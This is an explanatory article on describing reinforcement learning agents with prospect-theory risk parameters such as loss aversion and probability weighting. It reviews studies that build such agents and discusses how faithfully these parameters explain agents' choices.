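# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by human risk preferences

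## Risk preferences, reinforcement learning and faithful explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Economists and psychologists describe how people choose between uncertain options with a few numbers, such as how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, or how much weight a small probability gets. Researchers now apply the same numbers to artificial agents, including language models, many of which are trained partly through reinforcement learning. Someone who asks why a trading program turned down a favourable bet may hear that the program is loss-averse, with a coefficient of 2.25. This short, familiar-sounding answer could refer to anything from how engineers trained the agent to what its neural network computes, and whether it is true depends on what is meant.

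### The reinforcement learning agent

The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses it for simulated contests between humans and AI systems. At each time step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The reward and the new state may be random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in most modern systems a neural network computes it.

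The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With d = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 39. The value function V gives, for each state, the expected sum of discounted future rewards under the policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + d · V(s′) ]

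Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Many learning algorithms start with rough estimates of V and, after every step, move the estimate on the left side of the equation slightly towards the quantity on the right.

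Because E is an average, V does not depend on the spread of outcomes. An agent that maximises V is therefore risk-neutral, and is indifferent between a sure return of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. This neutrality applies to the whole discounted return rather than to each reward, so a risk-neutral agent can look loss-averse, as *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows.

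### Choice under risk

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use two bets to show that an average leaves out how widely outcomes vary. One bet wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference between them, but nearly everyone else does. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-prone agent prefers the gamble.

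The certainty equivalent measures an agent's attitude to risk. It is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. In expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, an agent converts each outcome x into a utility u(x), then averages the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose u(x) is the square root of x and the gamble is an even chance of 100 or nothing. The expected utility is half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of a sure 25. The certainty equivalent is therefore 25, while the expected value is 50. This difference is due entirely to the curvature of u. If u were a straight line, the certainty equivalent would be 50, and if u curved upwards, it would be more than 50.

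Curvature of this kind cannot account for all human choices. In a pair of problems from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11·u(1 million) to exceed 0.10·u(5 million), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function can satisfy both, whatever its shape. People seem to treat an increase in probability from 0.99 to 1 as larger than an equal increase elsewhere on the scale.

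### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to cover departures like this one. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, then gave the version on which most later work relies, cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, where expected utility theory usually works with total wealth. The subjective value function, which has nothing to do with the value function V of reinforcement learning, converts each gain or loss x:

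v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b for losses

Exponents below 1 flatten the curve for both gains and losses, so the difference between 100 and 200 matters more than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200. On its own, this makes an agent cautious when only gains are at stake and inclined to gamble when only losses are. The loss-aversion parameter λ scales up losses. With λ = 2 and equal exponents, losing 100 weighs twice as much as winning 100.

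A weighting function replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Losses have a function of the same form, with its own parameter δ. With several possible gains, the weights come from cumulative probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die, winning the number shown if it is even and losing that amount if it is odd. The gain of 6 gets the weight w(1/6). The gain of 4 gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), the weight of winning at least 4 minus the weight of winning more than 4. Cumulative weighting fixed a fault in the 1979 version, which weighted each probability separately and could rank one option above another that was at least as good in every respect. For a gamble with one gain and one loss, the cumulative step does not change the weights.

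The subjective value U of a gamble is the sum of the values v(x), each times its decision weight. Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, so researchers who fit the theory to data add a choice rule. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares language models' risky choices, gives the common logistic form:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · [U(A) − U(B)]))

Here k is choice sensitivity. At k = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and when k is large it almost always picks the one with the higher subjective value.

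The parameter values that recur throughout the literature come from the 1992 experiment, in which 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford each sat through three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A finer set of seven then narrowed the range, and Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest accepted and the highest rejected amount as the certainty equivalent. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its expected value, and a 95% chance at only $78. For losses the pattern turned round: a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. Separate fits for each student gave these medians:

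| Parameter | What it governs | Neutral value | 1992 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk curvature (exponents a and b) | Bend of the subjective value function | 1 | 0.88 for gains and for losses |
| Loss aversion (λ) | Extra weight of losses | 1 | 2.25 |
| Probability weighting, gains (γ) | Distortion of probabilities of gains | 1 | 0.61 |
| Probability weighting, losses (δ) | Distortion of probabilities of losses | 1 | 0.69 |

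With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 90% chance as about 71%.

Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the numbers. They called estimating such a complex model problematic, because a power function is only one of many shapes the theory allows, and a bad fit might result from choosing the wrong shape. Their data were also noisy, as the prices a student gave the same gambles in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55. Later estimates of human loss aversion vary with the method, so their estimate of 2.25 is better treated as a convention than as a constant of human nature.

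### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a coin flip pays 120 on heads and loses 100 on tails. Its expected value is +10, so a risk-neutral agent accepts. An agent with the 1992 exponent and λ, but no probability weighting, values the gain at 120^0.88, about 67.6, and the loss at −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129.5. Half of each adds up to about −31. Declining is worth 0, so the agent refuses, and it would accept a sure loss of nearly 20 to avoid the flip. Adding the 1992 probability weights only changes −31 to about −30. Choice sensitivity has a much larger effect, with the agent accepting about 4 times in 100 at k = 0.1 and about 42 times in 100 at k = 0.01.

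This agent would accept only if the prize rose to about 251. The median student in the 1992 study asked for less, $202, to make up for an even chance of losing $100. The parameters therefore overstate the reluctance of the people whose choices they were fitted to, at least on this sort of bet. Parameters fitted to a whole set of gambles can easily be wrong about some of them.

In this calculation the agent refuses because of λ. With λ = 1 and the exponent still at 0.88, the flip has a subjective value of about +5, and the agent accepts. But an agent without any λ can refuse the same flip. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) gives the example of a decision maker whose utility is the square root of total wealth. Because the curve flattens as wealth grows, a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. With this function, an agent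 that owns 200 refuses the flip of 120 against 100, because the expected utility of the flip is 13.94 and the agent already has 14.14. If the agent owns 1,000, it accepts, since the flip raises its expected utility from 31.62 to 31.73.

Unequal exponents can do the same within prospect theory. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that λ = 1 is compatible with loss aversion if the exponent for gains is lower than the exponent for losses. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.88, for example, the flip has a value of about −14.5.

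One refusal therefore reveals very little about its cause. Even if an observer knows that both exponents are 0.88, a refusal shows only that λ exceeds about 1.17. Offering the flip at different levels of wealth distinguishes curvature over total wealth from loss aversion around the status quo, because the square-root agent starts to accept as it gets richer, while the λ agent, whose reference point is its current wealth, does not. Gambles without losses provide no information about λ. In gambles with only losses, λ multiplies every subjective value equally, so the ranking stays the same and the choice rule depends only on the product of λ and the sensitivity k. A λ of 2 with a sensitivity of 0.05 then gives the same choices as a λ of 1 with a sensitivity of 0.1. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) accordingly treats λ as measurable only in mixed gambles, which combine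 a possible gain with a possible loss.

Even with mixed gambles, the label given to an agent's behaviour depends on the model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also fits a version without the loss-aversion parameter λ. This version estimates choice sensitivity separately for gains and losses and uses the ratio of the two sensitivities as a proxy for loss aversion. The same choices can therefore be described as extra weight on losses or as sharper discrimination among losses.

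Measures of risk attitude also disagree with one another. The λ agent would accept the flip to win 120 or lose 100 if its chance of winning rose above roughly 66%, whereas a risk-neutral agent needs about 45%. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) builds a measure of risk sensitivity from such probability thresholds and compares it with older measures based on curvature. The two kinds of measure can disagree when the gambles have different odds or when the agent distorts probabilities, so agents cannot always be ranked on a single scale of risk aversion.

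### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "this agent is loss-averse, with λ = 2.25" can be a claim about design, meaning that developers put λ into the objective that the agent learned to maximise. Anyone with the training code can check this. Waldner and colleagues designed some of their simulated players to maximise expected reward and others, which represent humans, to maximise a prospect-theoretic value. The claim covers only the objective, and the trained agent may not behave as the objective implies. Training may stop too early, or the environment may contain so few losses that λ hardly affects what the agent learns.

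It can also be a summary of behaviour, meaning that the agent's choices are close to those the formula generates with λ at 2.25. Prospect theory was only ever meant to summarise people's behaviour in this way. The explainer *Prospect theory* calls it an "as if" model because people do not carry out the calculations but act as though they did. Such a summary can be accurate even if the agent's developers had never heard of λ.

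It can also be a claim about mechanism, namely that something inside the network does what λ does in the formula. The network would then scale up losses relative to gains before comparing the options, and changing that internal quantity would change its choices as the formula implies. This is the strongest of the claims, and a good behavioural fit does not establish it. For example, an agent that refuses every bet with a possible loss above 80 would turn down the flip of 120 against 100, and a fitted λ of 2.25 might describe its choices well on a test set of similar bets. For an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 100, the formula implies acceptance by a wide margin. The agent would still refuse, because it follows a cap on losses and has no mechanism for weighing them against gains.

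### Faithfulness and how to test for it

The mechanism claim needs an explanation that is what research on explainable AI calls faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that led to the model's output. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) takes this definition from earlier work and concedes that it is loose. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. This warning concerns explanations in words, but it seems to apply at least as much to explanations by loss aversion, because most readers know the feeling of minding a loss and may accept the term for a machine on that ground alone.

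Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can reveal about faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* objects to tests that look only at outputs, because they measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another without examining its inner workings. The objection seems right when a risk parameter is claimed to describe an agent's internal mechanism, since two networks that make identical choices get identical scores on any behavioural test, whatever happens inside them. Prediction is still the proper test of a risk parameter as a summary of behaviour, and for many purposes a reliable summary is all a user needs.

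Five kinds of test are relevant to the claims. One is parameter recovery, which checks the fitting method before anyone applies it to an unknown agent. Researchers simulate choices from an agent whose parameters they know and check whether the fit returns them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how observers learn other people's values, reports such a check for utility functions of increasing size. The correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. Those functions are not prospect theory, so the figures do not apply to it directly, but CPT with a logistic choice rule has six parameters, enough to make the check worth running every time. Theory does not remove the need for the check. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a finite experiment may fail to recover an agent's utility function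 even when complete knowledge of the agent's preferences would single it out. The paper proves recovery under further conditions, chiefly that outcomes are in money and that more money is objectively better.

Predicting new choices guards against overfitting. The researcher estimates λ on some gambles, then uses it to predict the agent's decisions on others. Accurate predictions support the claim that λ summarizes the agent's choices on gambles of that kind.

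Transfer is a stricter test because the setting changes. The stakes or wording may be new, or the agent may have to learn the odds from experience. A single value of λ should fit all these settings if λ is a property of the agent. If it has to be refitted for each one, it describes the agent and task together. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports broadly similar instability in language models' decisions under epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge).

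A good score also means little until it is compared with the scores of rival models. Rivals to λ include the loss cap of 80, curvature over total wealth, and a plain statistical model with no psychology in it. *Seeing Through Risk* (2025) compared a CPT model with a simple logistic model on synthetic choice data. The CPT fit ended with λ below 1 and γ above 1, the opposite of the usual human pattern, which the paper attributes to weak identifiability or to an optimiser stuck at a poor solution. The logistic model stayed stable, but its coefficients closely matched the parameters that had generated the data, which suggests that the data favoured it. The result is therefore better evidence of how fragile CPT fits are than of which model suits real agents.

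Of the five, only intervention on the network tests the mechanism claim directly. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) makes a related distinction for verbal explanations, between tests that alter the input to see whether the explanation reflects the decision and a stricter requirement that the output causally depend on the stated reasoning. For a risk parameter, an input test would raise a gamble's prize step by step and check whether the agent starts accepting at the point λ implies. A network test would alter the internal activity that supposedly implements λ, for instance by adding a steering vector (a direction in activation space) to the network's activations, and then observe the agent's choices. According to the formula, increasing λ should raise the gain that the agent demands for a given risk of loss but leave choices between pure gains unchanged. If those choices also shift,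 the researchers have found something broader than loss aversion, perhaps curvature or a general reluctance to gamble.

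## Agents built with human risk parameters

Researchers who build a loss-averse agent with λ = 2.25 must also choose whether λ multiplies each negative reward or the total for an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and this choice can change the agent's behavior. Suppose an episode brings a reward of +10 and then a reward of −10, with no discounting, curvature or probability weighting. If λ multiplies each negative reward, the episode is worth 10 − 2.25 × 10 = −12.5, and the agent would accept a sure loss of up to about 5.6 (12.5 / 2.25) to avoid it. If λ applies to the total, the episode is worth 0, because there is no net loss to multiply, and the agent would give up nothing to avoid it.

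### Changing the reward

The simplest place for λ is the reward itself. Liu He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, puts it there in a simulated trader that can buy, sell or hold. The trader uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The raw reward is the change in the value of the trader's portfolio, and λ multiplies it whenever it is negative. With r* as the resulting reward, the update after each step is

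Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r* + d · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, d the discount factor and s′ the next state. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent has just observed and what it expected.

Only the reward has changed, so the Bellman equation and the usual convergence proof still hold. For the same reason, the agent is mathematically identical to a risk-neutral agent with a different reward function. Setting λ to 2 produces the same table of Q-values as doubling every loss in the environment.

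The effect of a per-step λ also depends on how long a step is. If a share's price moves each day by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then with λ = 2.25 each day of owning it is worth about −0.5, or about −100 over 200 days. If λ instead acts on the total change over the 200 days, owning the share is worth about −7. Calculating rewards hourly would make the agent even more reluctant to hold the same share.

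The experiments used a 200-day random walk of this kind as the market and set λ to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Moderate values brought no consistent improvement, and at 2.5 and 3 the cumulative returns fell faster. No setting was consistently profitable, which, as He notes, is what theory predicts for a random walk. But for any λ above 1, the best policy under the biased reward in such a market is to own nothing, and an agent that starts with no shares and never buys has a return of exactly zero. The falling returns therefore suggest that the agent never learned the loss-averse behavior its reward function implied. One likely reason is that its state recorded only the price range and not whether it owned any shares, although the reward depended on that.

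### Changing the response to surprises

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and apply a utility function u to the prediction error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ u( r + d · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ) − x₀ ]

The constant x₀ is an acceptance level, zero in their experiment. In the simplest version, u has slope 1 for positive errors and slope λ for negative ones, so a negative error lowers Q by λ times as much as a positive error of the same size raises it. Q settles where the two effects balance on average. For an even chance of +10 or −10 and λ = 2.25, it settles at the value q where 10 − q = 2.25 × (q + 10), which is about −3.85.

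Shen and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the slope of u stays between two positive limits. The power functions of prospect theory violate the last condition near zero, so Shen and colleagues replace that part of the curve with a short straight line.

Here the reference point is the agent's own current expectation. A loss that the agent fully expects produces no error, and λ has nothing to act on. The following values all assume λ = 2.25, no discounting, no curvature and no probability weighting:

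| Episode | λ on each reward | λ on the prediction error | λ on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, then −10 | −12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A certain −10 | −22.5 | −10 | −22.5 |
| Even chance of +10 or −10 | −6.25 | −3.85 | −6.25 |
| Even chance of +20 or 0 | 10 | 6.15 | 10 |

The gamble in the last row has no losses, so prospect theory's λ, with a reference point of zero, does not change its value. Applying λ to the prediction error lowers the value, because winning nothing falls short of what the agent expected. Used this way, λ acts as a general aversion to risk, and calling it "loss aversion" is misleading unless the reader knows that a loss here means a shortfall from expectation.

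To find out whether people learn this way, Shen and colleagues had 30 young adults play 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, players made three investments of 0 to 3 euros in fictional stocks, and the size of each investment determined which stock came next. Investing boldly led to the most profitable path. Seventeen players mostly took that path, six mostly took the cautious path, which lost money on average, and seven showed no clear preference.

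They then fitted three learning models to each player's choices: standard Q-learning, the model that applies u to the prediction error, and a model that applies u to the reward. The two utility models used the same family of curves, so they differed only in where u was applied. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The prediction-error model scored 500 points lower than standard Q-learning, while the reward model scored only 23 points lower. For these players, where u was applied affected the fit far more than whether the model included a utility function at all.

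It is less clear how well the fitted model agrees with prospect theory. Most players' curves flattened out in both directions, as the theory's subjective value function does. But applying a curve to the prediction error also distorts probabilities. In the paper's examples, this shape makes an agent underweight small chances of the better outcome and overweight large ones. People typically do the reverse, which would require the opposite curvature. Shen and colleagues match the agent's pattern to prospect theory's weighting of losses, but Tversky and Kahneman's function for losses also overweights small probabilities. The curvature that matches prospect theory's value function therefore conflicts with its probability weighting.

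The players were in a brain scanner during the game. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region that earlier studies had linked to reward learning. However, the analysis left out the rewards because they correlated above 0.7 with the errors, so the striatal activity may have tracked plain reward. The Q-values are better evidence, because those from the risk-sensitive model correlated with activity in the insula, striatum and cingulate cortex, while those from standard Q-learning predicted no activity, even at a lenient threshold. This gives some support for the risk-sensitive model as a mechanism in people, though the evidence is correlational.

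### Why the whole return breaks the Bellman equation

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise the CPT value of the total reward X in an episode:

C(X) = ∫ w₊( P(u₊(X) > z) ) dz − ∫ w₋( P(u₋(X) > z) ) dz

Both integrals run over z from zero to infinity. u₊ and u₋ are the gain and loss sides of the subjective value function, both taken as positive, and w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions. This form of the 1992 theory also covers continuous outcomes, and it treats the whole episode as one gamble. Treating the episode this way is closer to prospect theory than using a per-step λ, but the usual learning algorithms don't apply because C has no Bellman equation.

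Part of the trouble is the reference point. Suppose the last decision of an episode is whether to accept a coin flip that wins 12 or loses 10, with losses weighted by λ = 2.25, a reference point of zero and no other distortions. An agent that has earned nothing should refuse, because the flip is worth 6 − 11.25 = −5.25. An agent that is 10 ahead should accept, because its total will be 22 or 0, which averages 11, and refusing leaves it with 10. An agent that is 10 behind should also accept, because its total will be 2 or −20, which is worth 1 − 22.5 = −21.5, and refusing is worth −22.5. The right action in the same state depends on past rewards, so a single number V(s) cannot give the state's value.

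Adding the accumulated reward to the state solves this problem, but not the one that probability weighting causes. Suppose an agent wins 100 if two coin flips both come up heads, and may stop after one head and take 50. Let γ be 0.61 and the subjective value function be linear. Before the first flip, the plan to continue offers a 25% chance of 100. The decision weight is 0.29, so this plan is worth 29. The plan to stop offers a 50% chance of 50, with a decision weight of 0.42, so it is worth only 21. After the first head, however, the remaining flip is worth 42, which is less than the sure 50. A Bellman recursion works backwards from the end, so it would select taking the 50 and miss the plan worth 29.

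An algorithm can keep the recursion only by maximising a different objective. Shen and colleagues' prediction-error agent has a Bellman equation because at every step it applies a risk-sensitive operator to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Lepel and Barakat cite earlier work by Ramasubramanian and colleagues that also preserves the recursion, by adding up a separate CPT value for each period. These objectives can rank the same policies differently, as in the example of +10 followed by −10.

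The whole-return objective also changes the form that the best policy can take. In an ordinary Markov decision process of finite length, with finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy always picks a definite action in each state at each time step. Lepel and Barakat prove that a CPT agent may do better by choosing at random. For example, with γ = 0.61 and no curvature, CPT values a 50% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 225 at about 42 each. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has a 25% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 225, which CPT values at about 48. The mixture is worth more because it lowers the chance of the large prize from 10% to 5%, and CPT exaggerates small chances the most. Anyone recovering parameters from such an agent's behaviour could easily mistake this deliberate randomness for low choice sensitivity.

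They also prove that the best policy may have to depend on more than the current state, even with exponential utility functions, which require only the current state and the time when probabilities are not distorted. If the reward is a fixed function of state and action, the agent needs only the current state, the time and the reward accumulated so far. A network trained for this objective may therefore be unable to represent the best policy if its inputs leave out the accumulated reward.

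### Training a network on the CPT value

Without a Bellman equation, an agent can still learn by adjusting its policy directly. The standard method, REINFORCE, runs the policy for a batch of episodes and then makes the actions in each episode more or less likely in proportion to the episode's total reward R. Lepel and Barakat show that the same method works for CPT with another number, φ(R), in place of R:

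∇J = E[ φ(R) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the CPT value, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of the action taken at time t given the history so far, and ∇ is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises a quantity fastest. φ(R) is the subjective value of R if there is no probability weighting. Otherwise, the algorithm divides that value into thin slices and multiplies each slice by the slope of the weighting function at the probability that a return's subjective value exceeds that slice. It estimates these probabilities by sorting the subjective values of the returns from a second batch of episodes. The usual weighting functions are steep near 0, so episodes with rare, extremely good or bad returns have an outsized influence on learning.

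The paper proves only that, under its conditions, the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the network no longer help. This may not be the best policy. The proof also assumes a weighting function whose slope changes gradually. Tversky and Kahneman's function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so the proof covers only versions modified near those points.

*Deep CPT-RL* (Markowitz, Chau and Wang, 2021), an earlier method, uses trial and error instead of this gradient. It first trains a network in the ordinary way to maximise expected reward. It then freezes everything except the last layer, resets that layer to random values and retrains it on the CPT value of whole episodes. Each update shifts all the layer's weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, runs episodes with both versions and moves the weights towards the version with the higher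 CPT value. These comparisons are too noisy to train a deep network from scratch, but they are accurate enough to train one layer.

They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowd of pedestrians. The CPT agent had fewer bad outcomes than the agent that maximised expected reward, but was slightly slower. The method also helps with explanation, though the paper does not pursue this. The CPT agent keeps the earlier layers that the risk-neutral agent learned, so any difference in their attitudes to risk must come from the last layer. This considerably narrows the search for a mechanism, although it does not show that anything in that layer corresponds to λ.

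Lepel and Barakat illustrate their method with two choices. One is between a sure gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and the other has the same numbers as losses. An agent trained with ordinary policy gradient learned to gamble for gains and play safe with losses, which maximises expected reward. An agent with a concave exponential utility played safe in both cases. The CPT agent played safe with gains and gambled with losses, the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky observed in people. Its λ of 2.5 cannot have contributed, since neither choice mixes gains with losses, but its exponent of 0.6 is enough to produce the reversal. An agent with the 1992 medians would not show the reversal, because it would narrowly prefer the sure loss as well as the sure gain.

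In a simulation of Bitcoin trading, lower reference points and lower exponents each gave higher CPT returns. Both changes alter the scale on which these returns are measured, so the higher values do not show that the agents traded differently or made more money.

*Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026), a blog post with code, tests λ more directly. It uses the same policy gradient in a grid world where an agent walks beside a cliff and gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. The reward is −1 for each step, −1 for reaching the goal and −30 for falling. An ordinary REINFORCE agent took a middle path 57% of the time. A CPT agent took the safest path 58% of the time with λ = 1 and 79% of the time with λ = 2.25.

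Velez attributes the rise to loss aversion, which makes even small risks intolerable. But every possible return in this grid is negative, so if the reference point was zero, λ could not have changed which path was best. It did make every learning signal larger relative to the entropy bonus, a term that keeps the policy random early in training. The agent with the higher λ may therefore have more consistently taken a path it already favoured. One could test this by multiplying all subjective values by 2.25 while keeping λ at 1 and seeing whether the safest path again reached 79%.

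### Prospect-theoretic agents in games

Other researchers have built human risk parameters into agents that compete or cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* (Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) modifies MADDPG, an algorithm in which every agent has an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how much reward they will bring. According to the abstract, the new version, CPT-MADDPG, transforms values in the updates of both networks.

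In the main algorithm's equations, however, the critic learns ordinary expected reward, and CPT enters only through a factor exp(νΦ) that multiplies the actor's update, where Φ is the CPT value of recent returns and ν sets its influence. Because this factor is always positive, it changes only the size of the actor's steps, not their direction, if Φ is a single number for each batch of experience, as the description suggests. The agent would then still learn to maximise expected reward, and λ would affect only how fast it learns. In extensions where agents see one another's utilities or adjust their own parameters, the critic's target does include transformed values. Determining which version produced which result would require the code.

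The experiments often changed the exponents, λ and weighting parameters together, so the results do not isolate the effect of λ. In a game of tag, a setting described as risk-seeking gave the pursuer occasional spikes of high reward, while an "extreme" risk-averse setting reduced the variation in reward, slowed learning and lowered the average reward. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, a "moderate" setting sped up early learning and an extreme one reduced final coverage. But the paper lists the same values for the extreme setting in tag and the moderate setting in the landmark task: exponents of 0.88, λ = 2.25 and the same weighting parameters. When the agents adjusted their own parameters during training, rewards swung widely and learning did not converge.

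In a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder pays its own bid, the CPT agents bid close to the maximum and their average reward eventually fell below zero. Lalmohammed and colleagues see this as the overbidding found in earlier work with CPT bidders. But a bidder can lose money in this auction only by bidding more than the item is worth to it. Such a bid brings either a loss or zero, while bidding the item's worth always brings zero. With a reference point of zero, the higher bid therefore has a lower CPT value, whatever the value of λ. An agent that maximised its CPT value would not have made these losses, so they look more like a failure of training than a human bias.

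In Waldner and colleagues' repeated two-player games, prospect-theoretic agents use Q-learning to estimate payoffs and apply prospect theory only when they choose. Some of these agents know the payoffs in advance and others have to learn them. The effects ranged from barely distinguishable behaviour to known anomalies of prospect theory and some unexpected results. One theoretical reason the parameters may have no visible effect is that, when the reference point is the outcome a player expects in equilibrium, the equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same as for players who maximise expected reward. Differences appear in equilibria that involve randomising.

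### Are such agents interpretable by design?

Lalmohammed and colleagues present their method as a way to make agents more interpretable, and the idea has some merit. A designer can see what λ contributed by retraining the agent with λ = 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. This is not possible with a parameter that only summarises behaviour. The windy grid world experiment makes this kind of comparison, and it supports a causal claim about training, although the reason for the effect is unclear.

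Only the objectives of these agents are readable, however. In the trading and auction experiments, the agents appear to have missed policies that scored higher on their own objectives. Lepel and Barakat gave their networks at most one previous state as extra input, which generally carries less information than the accumulated reward that their theorem identifies as sufficient. They found the performance decent, but such a network may be unable to represent the best policy. Testing is therefore needed to determine whether an agent's behaviour shows the risk attitude it was trained to have.

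The reference point is a further problem because it can reverse the effect of the other parameters. Suppose an agent with λ = 2.25, exponents of 0.88 and no probability weighting must choose between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. With a reference point of 0 or 50, it takes the sure 50. With a reference point of 100, the sure 50 is a certain loss, and the agent gambles. The same thing happened in another grid world built by Velez. The ordinary agent always took the safe path, while the CPT agent, whose reference point was near the best return of the risky path, took the risky path 28% of the time.

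Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point should be, and designers set it in very different ways. The crowd-crossing robot of Markowitz and colleagues had a reference point that changed with the outcome of the episode. Its reward function did not explicitly penalise collisions, but the robot received no further progress rewards after one, so whether a collision counted as a loss depended on the designers' choice of reference point. Lepel and Barakat suggest learning the reference point from data about the people an agent is meant to serve. No such data exist for an agent that is not modelled on anyone in particular. Such an agent's λ can explain its choices only if the designers also disclose the reference point and whether λ acts on rewards, prediction errors or the total.

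## Networks trained to a known risk attitude and then tested

Parameter-recovery tests usually simulate choosers that follow a formula exactly. Several groups have come closer to the real problem of explaining a trained agent by training a neural network towards a chosen risk attitude and then checking whether its choices show that attitude. A mismatch can mean that the network never learned the attitude or that the test choices were a poor measure of it. Studies that fit prospect theory to language models that were not trained towards a chosen risk attitude have no known answer to check their results against.

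### Bandit players with a chosen risk parameter

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, control the attitude with a single number, the risk parameter β. Negative values make an agent risk-averse, zero makes it risk-neutral and positive values make it risk-seeking. The parameter defines the certainty equivalent F of an uncertain reward X:

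F = (1/β) · ln E[ e^(β·X) ]

A very negative β pushes F towards the worst possible reward, and a very large positive β pushes it towards the best. If X has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, F equals its mean plus β/2 times its variance.

Learning F from experience is awkward, because a single observed reward gives an unbiased estimate of an average but not of the logarithm of an average. The paper's learning rule needs only the latest reward x and the current estimate v:

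v ← v + 2α · s · (x − v), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x − v)))

With β = 0, s is always one half, which gives the ordinary update with learning rate α. With β = −1, a reward 2 below the estimate moves the estimate about seven times as far as a reward 2 above it. This ratio grows with the size of the prediction error, whereas it was fixed when Shen and colleagues weighted disappointments more heavily by applying λ to the prediction error.

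For Gaussian rewards, the estimate settles exactly at F. When β is negative, F is below the mean, so rewards a given distance above F are more common than rewards the same distance below it. The rewards above F also get less weight, which exactly offsets their greater frequency. Other distributions lack this balance. When Delétang and colleagues drew rewards uniformly from −2 to 2, the estimates did not settle at F, although a higher β still gave a higher estimate. For non-Gaussian rewards, β may therefore rank agents by risk attitude without measuring exactly how strong each attitude is.

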